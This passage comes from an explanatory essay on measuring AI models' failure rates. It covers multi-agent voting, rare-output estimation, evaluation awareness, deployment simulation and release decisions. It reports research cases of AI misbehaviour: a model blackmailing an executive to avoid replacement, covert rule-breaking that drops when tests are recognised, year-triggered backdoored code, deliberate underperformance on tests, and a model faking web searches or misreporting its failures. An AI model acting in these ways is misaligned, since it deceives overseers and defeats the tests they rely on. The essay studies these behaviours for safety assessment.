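| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 49% | 89% | 82% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 42% | 91% | 55% | 68% |

The paper's conclusions don't match these numbers. It ranks GPT-4o second and puts all four models between about 80% and 87%. The priors are far too weak to explain the difference, so its overall ranking is unreliable.

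Its point about profiles doesn't depend on that ranking. GPT-4o's success rate on reading would be 87% if school reading tests made up 10% of the reading tasks, but 59% if they made up 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's would fall only from 89% to 85%. The chance of completing every task in a series also falls quickly as the series gets longer. A model that succeeds 81% of the time has only a 12% chance of completing ten tasks in a row.

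The paper also compares HIP-LLM with simpler Bayesian methods on simulated data with a true success rate of 0.586. With 1,900 tests and the correct profile, HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 0.574 to 0.582, while a simple model with well-chosen priors gave 0.580. With 19,000 tests, all the methods gave similar results, although for two of the three profiles there, the printed HIP-LLM medians lie outside their 90% intervals, which is impossible. HIP-LLM's advantage is that an assessor can see how much the conclusion depends on the priors and the profile, but these results don't show that it is more accurate.

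The method doesn't model grading errors, and it takes the definition of failure as given. Sonnet 4.5's success rate on Python tasks rose from 47.1% to 49.4% when the researchers counted a task as a success if any of three attempts worked, instead of only the first. They also kept one conversation going through 300 questions to test tasks that share a memory. They recalculated the results with success rates for that benchmark of up to 94.5% instead of 91.5%, and the estimates changed smoothly. The recalculation shows how a different success rate affects the result, but not whether the formula works when one task's outcome depends on the previous one. The researchers exclude agents that carry memory from task to task.

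### Systems of several agents

Developers also build systems in which several language models divide up a task or check each other's answers. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends HIP-LLM to such systems and tries it on software that looks up the hazards of chemicals. One agent finds a substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, a second turns the page into images, and a third reads the official hazard codes from them. The researchers tested three models as the third agent, both separately and together, with a majority vote on each code. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the codes in the agency's record.

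They ran each model ten times on nine substances and lost three of the 270 calls to server errors. They had no usage log, so they simply declared a profile in which 80% of requests concern substances with two or more codes. The results were:

| System | Failed runs | Estimated pfd |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
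| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Majority vote, observed | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Voting was much better than using the weakest model but not clearly better than using the best one. GPT-5-mini never failed in these runs, and the two weaker models can outvote it. A designer considering a vote should therefore compare it with the best single model.

The vote can also fail because of the program that counts it. If this program fails with probability $\theta_V$ and at least two models fail together with probability $\Phi$, the system's pfd is

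$$\theta_V + (1-\theta_V)\,\Phi$$

However many models vote, the pfd can't fall below $\theta_V$. The calculated range in the table assumes $\theta_V$ is 0.001. If it were 0.05, the range would be 8.3% to 10.8%, hardly better than Gemini alone. The one failure in the experiment came from this part of the system. A Gemini call failed because of a server error, so the other two models had to agree, and one of them left out a code. Voting also can't correct a mistake that an earlier agent passes to all three models, such as the wrong page.

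The calculation assumes that the models fail independently. If they did, Gemini and Qwen should have failed together in about three runs, but they never did. This is only weak evidence that voting works better than calculated, because the failures were concentrated in a few substances. All of Gemini's failures came from one of the seven substances with several codes, and all of Qwen's came from three others. Even if the models' weaknesses were unrelated, there was a 4 in 7 chance that they would fail on different substances.

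If Gemini's difficult substance had been one on which Qwen always failed too, the vote would have failed on about 10% of such requests, more than twice the calculated rate. The researchers allowed only for shared causes that make all three models fail at once. Because GPT-5-mini hardly ever fails, this raised the upper limit only from 6.2% to 7.2%. They did not allow for shared failures of the two weaker models, which matter much more here.

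The ten runs per substance make the evidence look stronger than it is. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that the 267 completed calls are worth between 9 and 267 independent tests. For GPT-5-mini alone, 90 independent passes would give a 95% bound of 3.3%, but nine would give 28%. When the researchers counted each substance once, the range widened to 0.4–34% for GPT-5-mini and 5–41% for the vote. With so few substances, the evidence can't show whether GPT-5-mini or the vote is better. These ranges reflect only the choice of prior and don't include sampling error.

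The researchers also chose the substances by hand. The substances' hazard codes are public, so a model might have remembered some of them from training instead of reading the page. The researchers didn't specify a dated version of GPT-5-mini or Gemini, so it would be hard to tell whether the results still apply to the models now available under those names.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

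None of these methods helps much with failures too rare to appear in testing. Jones and colleagues try to predict such failures from prompts on which the model nearly always behaves well. They define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one response to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A prompt may produce a safe answer in every test and still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

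They measure this probability for each prompt in a test set and look at how the highest values grow as the set gets larger. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Under assumptions from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, this level approximately follows

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

for large $n$, where $c$ and $k$ are constants estimated from the ten riskiest prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further factor of ten, one prompt in 10,000 will exceed 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will exceed 1.7%.

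Jones and colleagues first tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others from the same source. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. But the average error across all forecasts was a factor of about 50, so those that missed by more than a factor of ten were typically off by a factor of thousands. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest.

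In most of these tests, "failure" meant producing one exact sentence or keyword, because calculating the probability of that output takes little compute. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 whole responses per prompt and checked them for useful instructions. They forecast whether the riskiest prompt would elicit such instructions more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

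The researchers also tried the method on behaviour that no user had asked for. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then used multiple-choice questions to see whether it would choose to gain power or avoid being shut down. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 where no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer the likelier one. The simpler method was off by 0.12 and 0.18 respectively. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

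The forecasts covered deployments at most about 1,000 times the size of the test set. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion uses would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue, but checking it directly would take millions or billions of prompts. The forecasts also depend heavily on the ten riskiest prompts in the sample. If one real prompt in a million is in an unusual format that the model handles badly, the ten riskiest of 1,000 ordinary prompts may not reveal the problem. The study didn't cover changes in the mix of prompts after release.

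When a prompt rarely elicits an unsafe response, measuring the probability can take a great many responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes using importance sampling to reduce that number. The method alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, samples responses from that version, and weights them by how likely the original model would be to produce them. This gives a probability for one prompt at a time, so a developer still has to know how often people will use similar prompts.

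### Estimating rare outputs from inside the model

Another approach uses a model's internal numbers to estimate the probability of an unobserved failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods on very small models of one, two or four layers. The inputs were strings of randomly chosen tokens, and the "failure" was the model choosing one particular token next. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so the token would usually not appear in an ordinary sample of that size.

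Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token and use importance sampling to correct for the search. A third, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition*, doesn't need to find such an input. For each sample, it records the numbers from which the model calculates its final scores and splits them into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent. The two search methods were the most accurate, and all three were more accurate than ordinary sampling.

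Wu and Hilton were still interested in methods that don't search, because a search can be hopeless even when the probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that turns its input into a scrambled code called a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the codes as random gives the probability of each.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examined how these methods fail. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found nothing, so the estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, because the two parts aren't really independent.

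Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into steps. If one sample in ten gets part of the way towards the token, one in ten of those gets further, and so on for six steps, the probability is about one in a million. The method fits a distribution to the model's internal numbers and moves through it one step at a time. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token. Which method is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If underestimating a danger is much worse than a false alarm, the older method's tendency to overestimate is an advantage.

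These experiments used the same small models, random strings and single tokens as Wu and Hilton's. The new method can also count internal states that no text would produce. Even the "true" probabilities were uncertain, since a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and don't claim they are bounds.

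### Users who look for failures

As with other software, a bound on failures in ordinary use doesn't hold when people search for inputs that make the model fail. Wu and Hilton give this as one reason for studying very rare inputs. A model could fail on fewer than 3 in 10,000 ordinary requests and still fail for nearly everyone who tries to make it fail.

Random variation between runs helps people who are trying to misuse a model. If a prompt works once in 100 attempts, somebody who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. They can also learn from each refusal and change the next prompt, whereas Jones and colleagues assume in their misuse forecasts that people don't adapt. Once a prompt works, whoever found it can pass it on to thousands of others, which changes the operational profile.

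Developers can also search for failures deliberately, but the results don't give a failure rate. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use, and can miss others because the testers looked in the wrong place. If a team searches for a month and finds nothing, that suggests failures are hard to find for people with similar skills, tools and time. It doesn't put a limit on how easily someone using a different approach could find one.

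## Whether tests of AI models resemble their use

A failure rate measured in tests applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. The test tasks may differ from the work people bring to the model, and people may use it differently after release. The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently as a result.

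Ariane 5 and the Patriot failed because their tests didn't match their use, but neither system behaved differently because it was being tested. The toy shutdown system receives only a temperature, so a reading of 310 has the same effect whether it comes from a simulator or a reactor. Some programs behave differently under a debugger, which slows them down, but this doesn't usually make them look better. The closest counterpart is Volkswagen's emissions fraud. In 2015 US regulators found that the company's diesel cars could recognise an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned on their full pollution controls only then. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

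Engineers had to write that code, so an inspector with access to it could find it. A language model learns from huge amounts of text, some of which describes tests of AI models, and anything in a prompt that looks like a test can affect its answer, even if nobody wrote code to make that happen.

### Benchmark scores and paid work

Some models now get nearly everything right on well-known benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores unfamiliar environments, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

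The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

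A month later, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so anyone choosing between them by that index would have missed this difference.

These averages come from few tasks, and the way Epoch selects them makes failure more likely. Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, it is less surprising to find that models fail all the remaining ones.

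The scoring method also explains part of the gap between benchmarks and work. A model can meet most of the criteria for a task and still rarely meet all of them. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office projects with thousands of scattered files, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects on which human judges find a model's work at least as good as a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Fable 5 a score of 15.8%, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index began.

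A fairer comparison keeps the kind of task the same. GDPval is a public benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that sells training data and tests to AI developers, wrote additional tasks for it and kept them private:

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
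| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

All five models did worse on the private tasks, which may simply be harder. But Fable 5 ranked last on the public tasks and first on the private ones, which a general increase in difficulty doesn't easily explain. The other models may have had more training on the public tasks or similar ones. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are misleading.

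### Telling a test from real use

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or real use. They scored the answers by *AUROC*, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for human judges.

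*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 746 transcripts and 12 models, most of them newer. The researchers picked the questions that worked best for each model, up to five from a list of 20, and asked the model those questions about every transcript. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

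The scores partly reflect how the researchers put the collection together. Of the real transcripts, 44% showed a model working as an agent, mostly on code, compared with 24% of the tests. A rule that called every ordinary chat a test would therefore score 0.60 from this difference alone. The wording of the question also matters. On two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 nearly always answered that the transcripts came from a test when asked about their origin, but that somebody wanted a practical task done when asked about the motive behind them.

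Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found a much clearer difference using real ChatGPT conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of the model at work. The copies labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. They relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations they mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

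A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so otherwise. Researchers therefore also search the reasoning that models write before they answer for mentions of being tested. In two groups of alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception and cheating, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was probably in such a test in 1.2% of runs in one group and 26.8% in the other, compared with 0.018% in real use. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

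### How much recognition could distort a result

Let $d$ be the share of tests that a model takes for tests, and $f$ the share of real uses that it takes for tests. Suppose it fails at rate $r_T$ when it takes something for a test and at rate $r_U$ otherwise. Its failure rates are then

$$\text{in tests: } d\,r_T + (1-d)\,r_U \qquad\qquad \text{in use: } f\,r_T + (1-f)\,r_U$$

The figures for GPT-5.2 give a $d$ of at least 0.989 and an $f$ of 0.054. If a model with $d = 0.989$ and the same $f$ never failed when it recognised a test and otherwise failed once in 1,000 times, it would fail about once in 90,000 tests but 86 times as often in use. If it passed 10,000 tests, only about 110 of them would count as evidence about its behaviour in use, so the 95% bound on its probability of failure on demand (pfd) would be about 2.6% instead of 0.03%.

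This calculation assumes that the model acts on everything it could detect if asked. Several experiments have examined how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In 2025 Anthropic published a test in which a model working for a fictional company discovers that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the difference, since the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

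Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI reported stronger evidence the same year. After they trained the model o3 not to take *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking rules, the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. When they changed the statements about being tested in the model's written reasoning, covert actions became rarer if a test was mentioned and more common if it wasn't. They therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising their tests.

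Other researchers alter the model's internal activity. Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, whenever it detected signs of a test. They then suppressed this detection inside the model, and it wrote code as it would in use, even when the prompt contained a sign of a test. But they had trained the model to behave this way, so they knew what to look for. Li and colleagues cite further experiments, some of them in Anthropic's reports on its own models, in which similar interventions changed how safely a model behaved.

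Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The model may do something harmful in a simulation because nothing there has real consequences.

A model could also pass every test without being good at recognising tests, if it misbehaved only when its input contained something testers can't easily imitate. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A tester who never gave the year as 2024 would have seen only secure code.

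### Tests made from real conversations

Developers can make tests more like real use by building them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues call their version *deployment simulation*. They take conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then writes the next reply. A third model grades the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools it used. After release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model, so the researchers can compare their forecasts with what happened.

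They applied this to four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly forecast the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI also has tests built from prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, but these cover only disallowed content, such as sexual content. In those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

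The method did less well when compared with simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave the closer estimate for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour but was no better on average. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. That still makes it useful, because a developer mainly needs a warning when a rate is about to change.

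The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software around the model and the real software. With a perfect copy of the real software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

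That remaining error measures the effect of using conversations from the previous model's users. It is small, but these models were released a few months apart and did similar things. When Williams and colleagues used older conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Outsiders can still learn something from such data, since predictions based on it were right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better. A model much more capable than the last one may attract new uses that no collection of old conversations would include.

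Simulated conversations also look much more like real use to the model. On each of the three measures of awareness, the rate in simulations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. GPT-5.2 would therefore classify at most about 14% of the simulations as tests. In the worst case calculated above, at least 8,600 of 10,000 simulated conversations would count toward the bound, which would stay close to 0.03%.

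Agents are harder to simulate because they edit files, run programs and send requests to other systems. Testers can't let an unreleased model do this on live systems, since it could cause the harm they want to forecast. Pan and colleagues mention cybersecurity tests in which agents escaped from the test environment and affected real systems. To avoid using live tools, Williams and colleagues had a language model make up the tools' responses, based on a copy of the code and records of earlier responses. They asked GPT-5.4 to pick the real session from a pair. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, about the rate expected from guessing. A more capable model might still notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

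A forecast can match the outcome even if the grader is wrong. If the grader misses half of all deceptive replies both before and after release, the two measured rates will agree, but both will be half the true rate. The grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and future models may reason less openly.

The study left out conversations from business customers and developers' own applications, as well as any chat with an attached file. Its simulations can also be too small to catch rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but at a billion conversations a day it would happen about 100 times daily.

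For new kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers aimed to detect any that occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations, or 30,000 a day at the same volume. Their automatic audit would have discovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, but they ran this check afterwards. This is also only one example, and the fault was fairly common.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced that the company had started using simulated deployment in its safety reviews, alongside targeted tests and deliberate searches for failures. Those searches are still needed to find rare and severe failures.

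### Staged release and monitoring

A developer can also release a model to a few users first. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations and planned to open it to paying users within days. Anthropic instead divides access by purpose. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Any paying subscriber can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations in fields such as cybersecurity must apply for Mythos.

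The first stage of a release is real use, so a model that classifies it as real use is correct. If the first users have 10 million independent conversations and a perfect monitor finds no severe failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. At a billion conversations a day, that still allows up to 300 severe failures a day. The bound also assumes that later users resemble the first ones. If the first users are selected organisations, they are unlikely to include the people most determined to misuse the model, and a stage lasting a few days can't reveal problems that develop over months.

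Monitoring should continue after the full release. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given kind of misbehaviour typically varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from changes OpenAI made, such as new standing instructions for the model, so a measurement from the first week may not hold for the tenth.

Researchers have paid little attention to how long test results stay valid. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on checking AI agents by their main concern. They assigned 105 to the agents' behaviour and only 14 to validity over time. The imbalance is large, although a single reviewer selected the papers and a count of papers doesn't measure their quality.

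As with other systems, the warning may come too late. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, the first case could be the disaster the tests were meant to prevent.

### What a release decision may rest on

The leading developers have published safety frameworks under which they test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level. Li and colleagues describe these evaluations as the main evidence for safety cases across the industry.

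The best argument for this approach is that a model can't do in use what it is unable to do at all. If testers establish that a model lacks a capability, developers need no operational profile, and it doesn't matter whether the model detects tests. To establish this, testers can try as hard as an attacker would to elicit the capability, then leave a margin for error.

Critics reply that failed attempts may reflect the testers' limits rather than the model's. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that models could be instructed to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while scoring normally on other tests. The argument from failed attempts also stops working as models improve, because a score of 100% on ExploitBench sets no upper limit on a model's hacking ability. The case for releasing such a model depends on its safeguards, as it does for Fable.

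Developers can test safeguards without trusting the model. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a team play the part of a model trying to cause harm, and measure how often the safeguards stop it. A model can't distort this result by recognising the test and behaving well, but the result applies only to attacks no better than the team's.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby come from critical-systems engineering, where assessors expect to understand thoroughly how any critical component behaves. They consider such understanding infeasible for large AI models. In *此安全非彼安全*, Zhao (2026) summarises their view that developers should therefore trust the model as little as possible and rely on monitors, independent guards and simpler parts that people can check. The safety claim should concern a particular system in a particular setting, not the model in general. A coding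 agent, for example, might need approval from a small conventional program before it can delete anything. Engineers could verify that program, and it would work regardless of why the agent tried to delete a file.

A guard works best when a simple rule can describe the dangerous actions. No short program can tell good medical advice from bad, so a guard for a chatbot has to be another AI model, with many of the same weaknesses. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a similar difficulty with self-driving cars, where a guard usually needs machine learning to perceive the road. Their approach also leaves much of the work to whoever builds the final system, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to decide whether to release it without knowing most of the systems that will contain it.

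Other researchers hold that evaluations can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2024 that tests can establish that a model is capable of at least some things, but not an upper limit on what it can do. They also thought that tests could not reliably assess the risks from models that act on their own. One success proves a dangerous ability, but a model may fail a thousand times because nobody found the right prompt. Even a perfect record may be misleading if the model can recognise tests. Barnett and Thiergart concluded that evaluations should not be the main way of ensuring safety.

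This argument can be answered in much the same way as Dijkstra's. Tests that can't prove the absence of failures can still show that failures are rare, and OpenAI's forecasts show that developers can check such claims against later use. But this answer covers only failures that are common enough to count and that the grader can recognise. It does little to address a failure that would be catastrophic even once, or a model that behaves well only while it sees signs of a test. For those dangers, Barnett and Thiergart have the stronger case, and a developer would need evidence other than the model's behaviour in tests, such as verified limits on what the model can affect.

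How much evidence is enough also depends on what people will do with the model. Shaw (2026) argues in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that assurances about generative AI can only be probabilistic, and that the confidence required should rise with the consequences of failure and the degree of automation. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of three may be good enough for a model that drafts emails for people to check, but it would be a poor basis for letting the same model run a company's payments unsupervised. Shaw also warns that successful products tend to take on new responsibilities. A business can give a released model control of its payments without a new decision by the developer, whose tests may have covered only drafting emails.
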